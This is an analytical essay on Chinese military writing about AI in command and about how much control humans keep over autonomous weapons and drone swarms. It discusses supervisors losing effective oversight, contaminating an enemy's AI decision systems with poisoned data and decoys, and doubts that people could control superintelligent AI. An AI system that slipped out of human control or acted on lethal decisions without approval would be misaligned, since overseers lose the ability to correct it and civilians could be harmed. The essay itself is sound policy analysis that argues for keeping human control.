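A May 2021 article in *PLA Daily* made a broader argument based on speed. It put the length of the OODA loop at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become slow and clumsy.

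The loops have become shorter, but this is weaker evidence for delegating decisions to machines than it seems. A person could give thirty 20-second approvals in ten minutes, so human approval cannot explain why the older loops took hours or days. Better communications and faster planning probably explain most of the gain. Many of the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh also had human operators on the ground, and were quick because they carried both the camera and the missile.

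### An aircraft near Taiwan

The scheme is harder to apply to a shot at an unidentified aircraft near Taiwan, because a single tactical action could have strategic effects. Suppose that tension is high but nobody has fired. A Chinese destroyer detects an aircraft 150 kilometres away, flying towards it at 250 metres a second and not answering the radio. It could be a Taiwanese patrol plane, an American one or an airliner with a broken transponder. At that speed, the aircraft will be over the ship in ten minutes. These figures are again illustrative.

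This is air defence, the first example Yuan and colleagues give of a task for machines. But the decision could also start a war, and they reserve the timing of wars for people. Their exception for politically sensitive cases gives the decision to the human commander, which is surely right, but it works only if somebody recognises that the case is sensitive.

If the software decides what is sensitive, the machine has made the most political judgement of the day. Officers could instead declare the whole area sensitive in advance, but the machine would then lose its authority over air defence where the PLA is most likely to need it. The exception for complex environments is even broader. The area around Taiwan is full of civilian ships and aircraft in peacetime, and in a war both sides would also jam each other's radar. Read literally, the exception covers almost any battle the PLA might fight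 there.

A rule based on the kind of target would work better. No crewed aircraft flies at 700 metres a second just above the waves, so a machine that fires only at objects that do is unlikely to shoot one down. A person would have to approve firing at anything else, and on the figures above there would usually be time. The rule would be imperfect because some anti-ship missiles are as slow as an airliner and would also need approval, but they would take 140 seconds to cover 35 kilometres. Yuan's group chose only defensive examples, so it may have had a similar rule in mind.

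Ten minutes might even be long enough to consult leaders in Beijing. But Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that new technology and the faster pace of battle may pull command up to the political level and bypass the qualified staff who would normally advise on a decision. A leader on a video link would see the same radar track as the captain but have much less experience in reading one. Leaving the decision to that leader would satisfy the principle that people make strategic decisions, but could still produce a worse decision.

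Direct human command does not guarantee a good result either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's combat system had recorded it as climbing. By the standards of Yuan and colleagues, this was a sensitive case in a complex environment, and a person was properly in charge. A joint decision, in which software gave the crew a prominent warning that the aircraft was climbing, might have saved the airliner.

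### The navy's newspaper and the PLA's journals

*The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) shows how the PLA explains military AI to its sailors. Zhang Long wrote it for *People's Navy*, the navy's official newspaper, as part of a series on intelligentized warfare, and the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published a translation. Zhang rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything. Zhang argues that AI can transform the form of war but not its political essence, and that the officers, soldiers and common people who take part still determine the outcome.

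In the same passage, however, Zhang expects future weapon systems to have a centre, a weak centre or none, and expects this to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". Both statements can be true, because the first, like Mao's doctrine, has little to do with who controls a weapon. Another article in the series is less cautious. According to the institute's director, Christopher Sharman, it praises unmanned systems for the flexibility they gain by eliminating the need for command and control.

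*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), is the best guide to more recent and more technical writing. It covers more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with news reports and officers' public statements. Much of this literature concerns the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers were working on AI for almost every step, including recognising targets, tracking ships, inferring the intent behind an enemy drone's actions and planning fire.

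One proposal shows how far the division of labour had shifted towards machines. Two authors from an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, want to replace fixed targeting plans with a model of "orders" and "dispatch", words Chinese readers know from ride-hailing and delivery apps. Headquarters would no longer decide in advance which unit strikes which target. A list of targets would go out in real time, and the system would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain on its own.

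In the terms of the 2019 scheme, this gives machines the allocation of resources, which Yuan's group would have transferred only in part. It is unclear from the passage who puts a target on the list, and the description of the model would fit either an officer or target-recognition software. If an officer does it, a person still chooses what to attack and the machine chooses how. If the software does it, the officer has very little left to decide.

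The study acknowledges that journal articles may not match what PLA units do. It found several reports of units using AI for logistics, but only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up the OODA loop, with no concrete applications or published results. It also judged that AI was well suited to observing and orienting but still too brittle for full tactical autonomy. That judgement concerns the models of late 2025, and such judgements have dated quickly.

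Wargaming may be further along. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, the Taiwanese analyst 張 names two Chinese AI decision systems, 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet"), and says they shorten the decision cycle. They can also infer what is in unobserved parts of the battlefield, which could expose forces that Taiwan has hidden. The article therefore recommends that Taiwan's navy contaminate the systems' data and use decoys to mislead them. A Chinese commander might then have a map on which some enemy units were observed, some were inferred and some are Taiwanese fakes. Unless the software labels them, the commander will find it hard to question any of them.

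### Choosing among a machine's options

An officer who chooses among plans that a machine has drawn up may be deciding very little. Suppose that software generates 500 plans for landing on an island and shows a general the three it ranks highest, all of which assume that the enemy's reserves are in the north. The general compares them carefully and picks the second. If the reserves are in the south, the choice among the three hardly matters, because they all share a mistaken assumption that the general had no chance to correct.

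Human staffs also discard most possibilities and present a general with a few, and a chief of staff can rig the choice by putting a good plan between two bad ones. Narrowing the options therefore cannot be a decisive objection to a machine. But staff officers disagree with each other, and a general can ask the most junior one what worries them about the plan. A single program produces all the plans from the same data and assumptions, and every headquarters that uses it will share its blind spots. Software could also generate objections to its own plans, probably faster than a staff could, but only if its designers build it to do so and the general has time to consider them.

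PLA authors have warned that algorithms may create "information cocoons", in which officers overlook sources and explanations that the system has not presented, according to Wang and colleagues at RAND. Chinese scholars also worry about errors that people would not make. An experienced officer knows that a human scout might mistake one type of tank for another, and will allow for that. But if software mistakes a pattern of shadows for a tank, the officer may miss the error because they would not think to look for it.

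These are warnings by informed people, not measurements of how often officers accept bad advice. But there are real cases, such as in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators believed it. They were in the loop throughout, but they had no independent reason to doubt the classification and only about a minute, which was too little time to look for one.

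High accuracy can make officers more likely to accept a system's advice without checking it. If a system gives good advice 90 times in 100, close to the figure reported in 2026 for China's "digital chief of staff", an officer who always agrees with it will be right 90 times and look decisive, while one who checks everything will be slower every time and benefit in ten cases at most. After a few months of good advice, most people would stop checking, so an enemy who can influence the system's data would benefit from waiting until then to do it.

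The PLA has so far responded mainly with training. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and make clear who is accountable. Others propose a standard AI curriculum and a library of cases in which people and machines worked together. Such training should help officers guard against mistakes they have learned to expect, but it would have helped the Patriot's operators less, because their main problem was a lack of time.

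Researchers are also studying how systems should present options, and some want the presentation to vary with the user, the stage of the decision and the degree of uncertainty. Showing uncertainty is clearly useful, but adapting to the user is riskier because officers who receive different versions of the same advice are less able to check each other. A system that learns what an officer likes to hear may also supply it, which is close to the flattery that *PLA Daily* warned about in June 2026.

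The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", its phrase for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may use advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. If so, the officers sharing decisions with a machine would be those who gain most from its advice and are least able to tell when it is wrong.

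The PLA could test in peacetime how well officers catch a machine's mistakes when they have little time. It could give them a series of machine-made plans, some with planted errors, and compare how many errors they catch in an hour with how many they catch in one minute. The published results for the digital chief of staff cover its speed and accuracy, but not whether the officers working with it would notice its mistakes.

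## The argument that machines will have to act without people

Officers can share decisions with software only while they can keep up with it. A minority of Chinese military writers expect officers to fall behind one day, and think the sharing will then end. Their argument, pieced together from several texts, has three steps:

1. Combat will become too fast and too complex for people to follow.
2. A side that waits for people to decide will lose to a side that does not.
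3. Armies will therefore take people out of the loop.

Each step in this argument could be wrong even if the one before it is right. Combat might become too fast for people to keep up with without the slower side losing the war as a result, and an army might accept a higher risk of defeat rather than give up control of its weapons.

### Li Minghai and the forecasts of 2019

The best-known forecast is Li Minghai's. When it appeared in January 2019, Li was a senior colonel and directed an institute for national security studies at the PLA's National Defense University, according to China Brief's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019). Li expected "AI decisions" to take over from "human brain decisions" and described three kinds. In human–machine decisions, an officer and a program each handle part of a problem. In cloud-brain decisions, a network of scattered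 units does much of the commanding, and in neural-network decisions, people take no part.

Suppose a commander wants to close an enemy port. In a human–machine decision, software estimates the effects of mining the harbour and of bombing the cranes, and the commander chooses. A cloud brain might detect that a submarine is already nearby and assign it the task. A neural network that decides alone would also decide whether to close the port. Li's last kind of decision therefore removes people from choosing aims as well as means, which faster missiles do not justify.

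In Iida's summary, Li made the forecast conditional on neural networks improving further and AI gaining a deeper self-awareness. The *PLA Daily* article of December 2024 gave AI's lack of self-awareness as one reason it cannot replace commanders. Both texts treat self-awareness as necessary for command, but they differ over whether a machine will ever have it. If planning a war turns out not to require self-awareness, Li's forecast could come true sooner than Li expected.

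Li calls the coming contest an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which the side with better algorithms forecasts the battle more quickly and finds the best way to fight it. Li thinks that side could even win without fighting, presumably because an enemy that foresaw its defeat would give in. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?* notes that Li offers no concrete steps towards building any of this, and it says the cloud brain may be many decades away. Those steps are still missing, but "many decades" now looks too long, at least for the software, because large teams of AI agents already work together on long projects.

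Other writers put more weight on speed. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Chai Shan argued in June 2019 that AI command systems will run through the OODA loop so quickly and well that they will replace people. That December, Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expected AI to move from assisting human commanders to being at the centre of command. Weapons with "higher-level AI" would coordinate operations, set the pace of battle, assess the situation and make decisions by themselves. A few weeks later, an article in *PLA Daily* (2020) summarized the idea in a slogan: informatized war has people in the loop, and intelligentized war has data in the loop.

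Dong Jianmin thinks the human brain is too slow for the coming battlefield, yet still keeps people in the chain of command. These views are in tension, but they show that a writer can accept the claim about speed without wanting to remove people from command.

### What *PLA Daily* printed in 2023

The best evidence of how common such forecasts later became is by Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined all the articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 of them. Of these, 132 (36 per cent) mention military AI. Forty concern decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people perceive and believe, and ten on awareness of the battlefield. (Takagi is wrong, though, that the 2017 Party congress did not mention intelligentization, since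 Xi called for it there.)

Many of the 40 articles simply want AI to help commanders decide faster. Some foresee three phases:

- AI improves human decisions. A commander preparing for a battle asks a language model, trained on ancient wars, which of them resemble the coming one.
- AI drafts the plans. The commander gives general guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan.
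- AI works through the entire operation, from planning to combat, and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

Experimental systems such as COA-GPT and the "digital chief of staff" already try to draft plans. Moving from there to AI dominance is a larger step than the one before it, because a shot cannot be undone, unlike a draft plan, which a general has time to reject. Takagi does not count how many articles expect AI dominance, so the figure of 40 measures interest in AI for decision-making rather than support for removing people from it.

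Takagi found that the writers expected AI dominance because of a set of exam results. AI had beaten 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, and had scored almost perfectly on the language part of an exam for graduate school. The writers inferred that there was a good chance that AI could surpass most commanders. These scores impressed Chinese officers in 2023, but they no longer reflect what AI can do. As of December 2026, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

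The inference is still weak, but for a different reason. In 2023 one could doubt whether the machine was clever enough, but today it is more natural to doubt whether an exam measures fitness to command. A commander has to assume that some reports come from the enemy and are meant to deceive, and the bar exam does not test the ability to deal with such deception.

One of the articles also drew on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned Go by playing against itself without studying human games. The writer concluded that AI could similarly learn to predict wars without human experience, and that only another AI might then be able to defeat it. But war, unlike Go, has no fixed rules for an AI to practise with.

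Other articles in the newspaper that year contradict the forecast. One says that until the "technological singularity" arrives, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it, and people will remain supreme on the battlefield. Some list ChatGPT's faults, such as being unable to update itself in real time and giving random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. The complaint about updating is out of date, since newer models can look things up, but the warning that an enemy might contaminate the data still applies.

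### Is combat too fast and too complex for people?

The argument about speed is separate from the one about complexity, and easier to check. Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey expect AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. A radar signal travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so decisions that fast are unrealistic. Millisecond decisions are realistic, but the time saved matters only when the rest of the engagement is also very short.

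Elsa Kania's 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Battlefield Singularity*, takes its title from an idea she found among PLA thinkers, that combat will at some point become too fast for human minds to keep up. This differs from the technological singularity in Takagi's survey, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, because it requires machines to be fast but not intelligent. The automatic guns that warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles are far less intelligent than any sailor, but they have long acted faster than a sailor could. Other decisions allow much more time, and a warship's captain may have a week to decide whether to enter a disputed strait.

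Machines outpace people in one task after another, so war as a whole does not become too fast for them at a single moment. Speed may never be the problem in some of the most important tasks.

Complexity is a weaker reason for removing people. The May 2021 article in *PLA Daily* that tracked the shrinking OODA loop also lists what makes command difficult in intelligentized war: an enemy that contests every decision, a complex environment, a rapidly changing situation, incomplete intelligence, uncertain limits to the confrontation and unclear rules of engagement. Software can help a commander follow a rapidly changing situation, but it can't clarify the rules of engagement, because they are a government's instructions on when its forces may shoot and someone in authority has to write them.

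Incomplete intelligence is a problem for machines too. Writers in Takagi's survey note that most battlefield data has no labels identifying what it shows, and that enemy decoys add false data. One writer thinks a system would need a quantum computer to learn within minutes or seconds, as combat would require. If so, the conditions that overwhelm a commander would also overwhelm today's software. In any case, armies have always handled complexity by delegating and summarizing, rather than by having generals follow every platoon.

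### Does the slower side lose?

How much an army gains by removing a person from a decision depends on how much of the delay that person causes. Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher. Confirming its position takes four minutes, an officer's approval takes one, and a missile fired at it takes 15 minutes to arrive. Without the officer, the strike takes 19 minutes instead of 20, a saving of five per cent. In defending against the anti-ship missile that arrives in 50 seconds, a 20-second approval uses 40 per cent of the available time. The argument for machine authority is therefore strong in missile defence but weak for most long-range strikes.

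The argument also assumes that the machine is as accurate as the people it replaces. Suppose 100 aircraft are in the sky, ten hostile and 90 friendly or civilian, and the software mistakes one in 20 of the 90 for an enemy. Acting alone, it would fire at four or five friendly or civilian aircraft. An army whose pilots fear their own air defences may have to ground its aircraft, which could do it more harm than slow approvals would.

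Even a side that wins most engagements through speed may not win the war. Takagi cites the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others, who claimed in the 1920s that bombers alone could win wars by terrorizing civilians. Takagi argues that no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of strategic bombing, and radar and anti-aircraft guns soon made bombing harder. Japan is a difficult case for this view, since it surrendered days after two atomic bombings in 1945, though by then it was also under blockade and at war with the Soviet Union.

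Takagi's other example is Germany's quick defeat of France in 1940, which shows that an army with new ideas about a technology can win very fast. But Germany later lost the war to countries it could not reach or finish off. In 1967, by contrast, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning and won the war within six days. Early speed seems to decide a war when the loser can't rebuild or won't go on fighting. Mao's strategy against Japan was to trade territory for time so that China could rebuild and keep fighting. A PLA officer who claims that the faster side wins therefore has to answer Mao's argument in *On Protracted War*.

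In a war over Taiwan, faster machines might well decide who controls the air over the strait in the first days, but a blockade, the supply of missiles and any American or Japanese intervention would take weeks or months to have their full effect.

Nuclear weapons also limit what speed can achieve. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI speeds up the OODA loop and makes forces more flexible in battles and campaigns, but does not affect the strategic stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. On that view, a great power that lost every fast engagement could still deter the winner with nuclear weapons. Qi (2021), writing at Peking University's School of International Relations, calls for debunking the myths that AI will make war ever faster, more precise and cleaner.

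### Will armies remove people?

Competition might lead states to take people out of the loop even if the military case for doing so is poor. A writer in *PLA Daily* described this in May 2020 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking a risk whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither took it. The writer thought AI was not yet robust or predictable, but that states would field it anyway because no great power dared to fall behind.

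This is a prisoner's dilemma only if an army is better off with unreliable AI than with none. An army whose machines shoot down its own aircraft has a selfish reason to hold them back, even without a treaty. As the machines become more reliable, that reason weakens and the pressure to use them grows. The danger therefore increases as AI improves, which is a reason to doubt that engineering alone will solve the problem.

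An article summarised in CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* in April 2022 calls "human-on-the-loop" control the development trend of intelligentized command systems in its title. It describes militaries as now moving into an intermediate stage with a human in the loop, in which officers and computers interact constantly and the computers take over some decisions. It predicts that as computers become more reliable, officers will trust them more and give up direct control. Commanders will then step in only when an operation needs a new direction, new targets or a different speed.

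Unlike Li's and Chai's forecasts, this one ends with people still taking part in the fighting. It also calls for displays that officers can understand easily, and predicts three-dimensional images, voice commands and eventually links between brain and machine, none of which would be needed if people no longer had a part.

However, the power to step in may make little difference. If a system engages a new target every second and its supervisor takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop the system, ten engagements will have started in the meantime. The officer would in practice be out of the loop, even though the manual still described them as on it and no one had decided to remove them.

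The same issue of the newsletter covers a *PLA Daily* article by a researcher at the PLA's naval research academy, who argues that people must still plan unmanned missions, watch how the machines perform and intervene, partly because the machines handle sudden changes badly and partly because their algorithms must comply with the laws of war. Both articles keep a supervisor who can intervene, and they differ mainly in whether they expect that supervisor to become less busy.

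A better reason for letting machines act alone is that people may be unable to reach them. Many of the Chinese specialists Bresnick studied doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war, but they also doubted that the PLA's communications would survive heavy fighting. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, the drone must continue alone or abandon its mission, however quickly its operator can think. This argument has limits, since an army can choose weapons that turn back when they lose contact. It also counts against Li's cloud brain, which depends on the links that the enemy would attack.

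### Rong and Hu's dilemma

In January 2025 *PLA Daily* published a long article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, called "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考). The newspaper's editors describe AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as intelligence on a par with that of people. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, but Rong and Hu mostly use the English abbreviation and clearly mean the human-level kind. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer system for wargames. His team had also adapted Qian Xuesen's workshop hall for military use, so he had spent years on ways for people and computers to work through problems together.

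Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it also to speed up science and to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. They then ask whether AGI could become the ultimate deterrent, a weapon so frightening that nobody dares to start a war against its owner. This raises a dilemma, because the weapon would deter much less if people kept the authority to fire, but giving up that authority would let machines decide whether people live or die.

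Deterrence would presumably suffer because an enemy could hope to strike before the people in charge had agreed on a response, or to cut them off from their weapons. This worry is fair for defences that have seconds to work, but much less convincing for retaliation. Nuclear deterrence has rested for decades on leaders who might take hours to respond, because an attacker expects retaliation to be terrible even if it is delayed.

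Handing authority to machines can also weaken deterrence. The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if the enemy believes that holding back will keep it safe. A machine that might fire by mistake gives the enemy less reason to believe this, and an enemy that expects an attack anyway has less to lose by fighting.

The choice is also less stark than Rong and Hu make it. Letting machines act only for a limited time and against certain types of target, as in the missile-defence example, would keep most of the benefit of speed where it matters. The dilemma remains only for weapons that must find and kill people without time for approval, a much smaller class than "intelligent weapons".

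Rong and Hu call for deep reflection on whether people should be in or out of the loop, but don't say who should have firing authority. Later they answer in general terms that AI must stay under human control and conform to human values, because people can't hand it all ethical, political and military decisions. They argue that war is fundamentally about "human nature", meaning what culture, history, behaviour and values have made of people, and that AI can hardly reproduce this. They think AI could still stimulate commanders' tactical imagination as a partner.

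This rules out complete delegation, but "not all decisions" still allows machines to make nearly every tactical one. One reason they give for human control of AI is that people might misuse it in a moment of passion. This is odd, because a commander who does so is already a human in control. The reason makes sense only if control means that a second person, or a rule set in advance, can restrain the commander.

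Rong and Hu raise a more serious difficulty themselves. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and they mention researchers who doubt that people could supervise a superintelligent AI. If those doubts are right, insisting on human control is not enough, and Rong and Hu propose no method for achieving it. They end by urging the PLA to embrace AGI boldly while remaining cautious, to strengthen supervision, and to learn how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

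### Forecasts, recommendations and warnings

Most of these texts are forecasts. Li, Chai, Chen and Cong describe what they think technology will do to command, and predicting that machines will replace people is different from planning to replace them. Officers forecast in order to prepare, so the two are easy to confuse in military writing. An editor who prints "machines will decide" probably expects readers to ask what the PLA should do about it.

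Explicit recommendations are more modest. The 2020 article with the slogan "data in the loop" says the PLA must clean data, search for signals and recognise patterns mainly by machine, with people assisting. That would take people out of much of the work of finding targets, but it does not give software permission to fire. The slogan alone does not make this distinction clear.

Several texts are warnings. The May 2020 article presents the fading of human supervision as a danger. The May 2021 article discusses the speed of modern combat, then AI's "black boxes", whose conclusions nobody can explain, and warns that more autonomy brings more potential risk. It adds that if much of the fighting is between unmanned systems, the risks will be incalculable and hard to control. Quoting its figures on the OODA loop as evidence of Chinese enthusiasm for autonomy therefore misrepresents the article.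 Rong and Hu's article is also mostly a warning, and it recommends studying AGI before an enemy can use it.

Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, predicted in 2019 that AI might one day make strategic decisions alone. His prediction does not show that China plans to remove people from the loop. China Brief said that no official doctrine was known to have adopted Li's ideas and concluded that one cannot treat them as authoritative. Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that the articles in their survey come from newspapers and other media, not research journals, and may not reflect what the technology can do.

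Takagi is less careful about this. Takagi shows that writers in a single year's newspaper disagreed about whether AI would dominate or merely assist, but then concludes that the PLA itself seems to intend to beat the American military by designing a new kind of war. That may be true, but the articles are better evidence that officers were arguing about it. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (June 2022) also summarised an article reporting that Xi Jinping had determined that people, not machines, are the decisive factor. "Decisive" is as vague there as elsewhere, but Xi's reported view is better evidence of the official line than a colonel's forecast.

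The forecasts could still do harm by encouraging militaries to build weapons that act without people. Li and Hu worked at the university that trains the PLA's senior commanders, and an officer who has learned that the slower side loses may ask for weapons that don't wait for a person to decide. If American planners mistake Li's prediction for an existing Chinese programme, they have a reason to remove people from their own systems. PLA writers, who follow American programmes closely, would then have new evidence that Li was right.

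## What it means to control a group of unmanned weapons

Chinese military writers describe two main ways of fighting with groups of unmanned weapons. In a manned–unmanned formation (有人/无人协同作战), the crew of an aircraft, ship or vehicle assigns tasks to uncrewed ones operating alongside it. In a swarm, many unmanned vehicles organise themselves, and the group's behaviour emerges from how they react to each other.

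Both arrangements can leave a person in charge, but what that person controls may be different. Someone may control a single vehicle, deciding where it goes and when it fires, or a mission, deciding what to attack, where and for how long. Someone may also control a group's behaviour by setting the rules that make its members spread out, gather or share targets.

### A crew and its uncrewed partners

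In an April 2023 *PLA Daily* article (81.cn, 2023), Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the National Defense University explained why a crew's uncrewed partners need some autonomy. The article describes the unmanned platforms of the time as not very intelligent. Platforms that depend entirely on the crew's control could not keep up with the quick, unpredictable changes of hard combat. Zhao and Lü therefore want the platforms to hold formation and avoid threats automatically, and to carry out the crew's orders with relative autonomy. The crew would set the starting point, the desired end state and the limits on how to get there.

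Suppose a fighter pilot leads four drones towards an enemy radar and steers each one for five seconds in turn. A full round takes 20 seconds, during which the fighter, at 250 metres a second, flies five kilometres while its pilot attends to other aircraft. Each drone goes 15 seconds without guidance, long enough for a missile at 700 metres a second to cover more than ten kilometres. Drones that can dodge by themselves will survive more often, and the pilot can think about the radar.

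This is a good argument for letting machines fly themselves, but a weaker one for letting them fire without approval. A drone may have to change course many times a minute, but it carries only a few missiles, so the pilot could usually find time to approve each launch. Zhao and Lü don't draw this distinction. Their list of automatic functions doesn't mention choosing a target, but "carrying out orders" could include it if the order is broad enough. An order to destroy any radar in a valley, for example, would leave the drone to choose its target, while an order to destroy the radar at a given position would leave it little choice.

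The 2023 article calls the uncrewed platform both a strong "partner" and an extended "arm" of the crewed one. Zhao had predicted in 2019 that machines would turn from servants into partners, but "arm" better describes most of the roles the article gives them.

Zhao and Lü would also put software between the crew and the drones. One system would assess threats, propose plans and revise them during the fight, and another would translate the commander's intentions into orders for each drone. The commander could concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming "key events" (关键事件). They don't define "key event", so the term could cover every missile launch or only a change of mission. They cite as a model a foreign system that lets an air mission commander manage several drones and requests confirmation at key decision points. The software would therefore determine when the commander has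 a decision to make, which is the same difficulty as with the unidentified aircraft near Taiwan.

The article also distinguishes three levels of control. At the lowest level, the crewed side receives data directly from a drone's sensors. At the middle level, it also controls the payload, meaning whatever the drone carries. At the highest level, it controls the drone's movements as well. NATO uses a similar scale for its drones.

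Zhao and Lü deny that the highest level is always the best. When a long-range reconnaissance drone works with an artillery or missile unit, they want a control station in the rear to fly the drone while the unit uses its pictures to choose targets, aim and assess the damage, because flying the drone too would distract the unit from its own job. The people who decide on a strike may therefore have no control over the drone that found the target. In this case that does not weaken human judgement, and could even improve it, since the unit has more time to look at the pictures. But Zhao and Lü justify the arrangement by its efficiency, and do not discuss who would be responsible for a strike based on a misleading picture.

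### How a swarm gets its behaviour

A swarm has no equivalent of the pilot who leads the four drones. In 1986 the American programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one the same three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, head the way they are heading, and stay close to them. The flock wheeled and split around obstacles much as real flocks do, although no bird led it and no rule described its shape. An armed swarm needs more rules, such as which drone goes after which target, but its behaviour also follows from the rules an engineer writes for its members and from what those members encounter.

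Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong describe the military advantages of swarms in a July 2021 *PLA Daily* article, also hosted by 81.cn (2021). They write of "bee swarms" in the air, "ant swarms" on land and "wolf packs" on the water. In their account, a swarm is hard to destroy, its members can act by themselves, and it can scout and attack a defence from many sides until gaps appear. Its members are also cheap to lose. Yang and Gao compare an American Predator drone, at about $3 million, with an F-22 fighter, at about $123 million plus its pilot.

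The comparison is too favourable to drones, because a slow Predator cannot do an F-22's job. Zhao and Lü want the drones in a formation to nearly match crewed aircraft in speed, altitude and manoeuvrability, which would make them much more expensive. A formation will therefore probably have a few expensive drones that a crew can watch individually, while a swarm will have so many cheap drones that nobody can watch each one.

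Yang and Gao did not expect swarms to replace crews soon. They thought that combining crewed and uncrewed forces would remain the most effective way to fight for a fairly long time, because people have a better grasp of the rhythm of a war. They also called unmanned combat immature, and expected people in the loop to have much less to do as it became more intelligent. Both predictions could be right, since an army can keep its crews but give them less to do in each attack.

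Most of the human influence on a swarm comes before launch. People supply the data, computing power and algorithms long before the battle. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that Chai Shan, the *PLA Daily* writer who expected AI to replace people in the OODA loop, also wrote in 2019 that improving these three things raises the probability of victory.

The rule for combining the drones' reports matters as much as the quality of each drone. Suppose 20 drones fly over a parked bus, and each has a five per cent chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. If the swarm attacks whenever any one drone reports a launcher, and the drones err independently, the chance that it attacks the bus is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If more than half of the drones must agree, it will practically never attack the bus. But drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, and no voting rule will help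 if an odd shadow on the bus causes all of them to misidentify it.

Testing one drone therefore reveals little about how the swarm will behave. An officer who knows only that each drone is 95 per cent accurate could badly misjudge the danger to the bus.

### A hundred drones and one supervisor

Suppose an officer sends 100 drones to search 200 square kilometres of coast for mobile radars and destroy any they find within the next 40 minutes. The officer has a map of the drones, can view any one camera and can send orders by radio.

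| What the officer controls | What the officer knows | How the officer can stop it | What happens under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | Its position and, on request, its camera picture | By steering or recalling that drone | The drone follows its program for a lost link: return, land, circle or carry on |
| The mission | The area, type of target and time limit in the order | By recalling all the drones at once | Only the limits the officer set before launch still apply |
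| The group's behaviour | Its pattern on the map, but often not the reason for it | By changing the rules or recalling the group | The swarm may split into parts that act on different information |

Control over each drone is mostly theoretical. If every drone needs a 20-second decision once every five minutes, the officer can handle 15 of them. Making one decision for each of the 100 drones takes more than 33 minutes, by which time the mission is nearly over. The officer can steer a few drones in trouble, but will depend on software to identify them.

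One person can control the mission, since a single order covers all 100 drones. However, that order can become outdated during the mission. If a convoy of ambulances stops beside a radar after 25 minutes, the officer may hear of it from other units, but the drones still have their original instructions. The officer can call off the attack while the radio works. If it is jammed, only the time limit, the area limit and the description of the target still constrain the drones.

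Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, but an area limit works only if the drone can determine its position correctly. Yang and Gao say Iran used electronic deception to capture an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011. Accounts of how Iran did it differ, but false navigation signals can make a drone miscalculate its position. It could then attack a radar at a civilian airport 20 kilometres outside its permitted area while recording its own position as inside.

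The group's behaviour is the hardest to control, partly because a swarm's resilience also makes it hard to stop. Suppose the officer orders all 100 drones home, but jamming keeps the order from reaching 40 of them. The other 60 turn back. Unless the designers have provided for this, the 40 will treat the 60 as losses, take over their share of the search and continue the attack, as they should if the enemy had shot the 60 down.

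Drones could relay a recall order to their neighbours, so that it would reach the whole swarm if one drone received it and the links between them still worked. But an enemy who forged a recall order could then send the whole swarm home. Codes make forgery difficult, but they don't prevent jamming.

The designers also have to decide what the drones do when they lose contact with the officer. Drones that attack until told to stop can't be called off if their link is jammed, while drones that need repeated permission, say once a minute, will stop attacking. An army that considers stray attacks the greater danger will require permission, but one that expects heavy jamming and badly wants the radars destroyed will be tempted to let the drones continue. The PLA has reason to be tempted, given the doubts about its communications in Bresnick's study. Yang and Gao list cutting an enemy swarm's links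 and attacking its nodes and mother ships as ways to defeat it.

A formation of four drones is easier to supervise than a swarm. The pilot can look at each drone in turn and is close to them, so the link can be short and harder to jam. But if the enemy shoots down the pilot, nobody nearby can give the drones orders. The swarm's supervisor is safer because they are hundreds of kilometres away, but that distance also makes their link to the swarm easier to cut.

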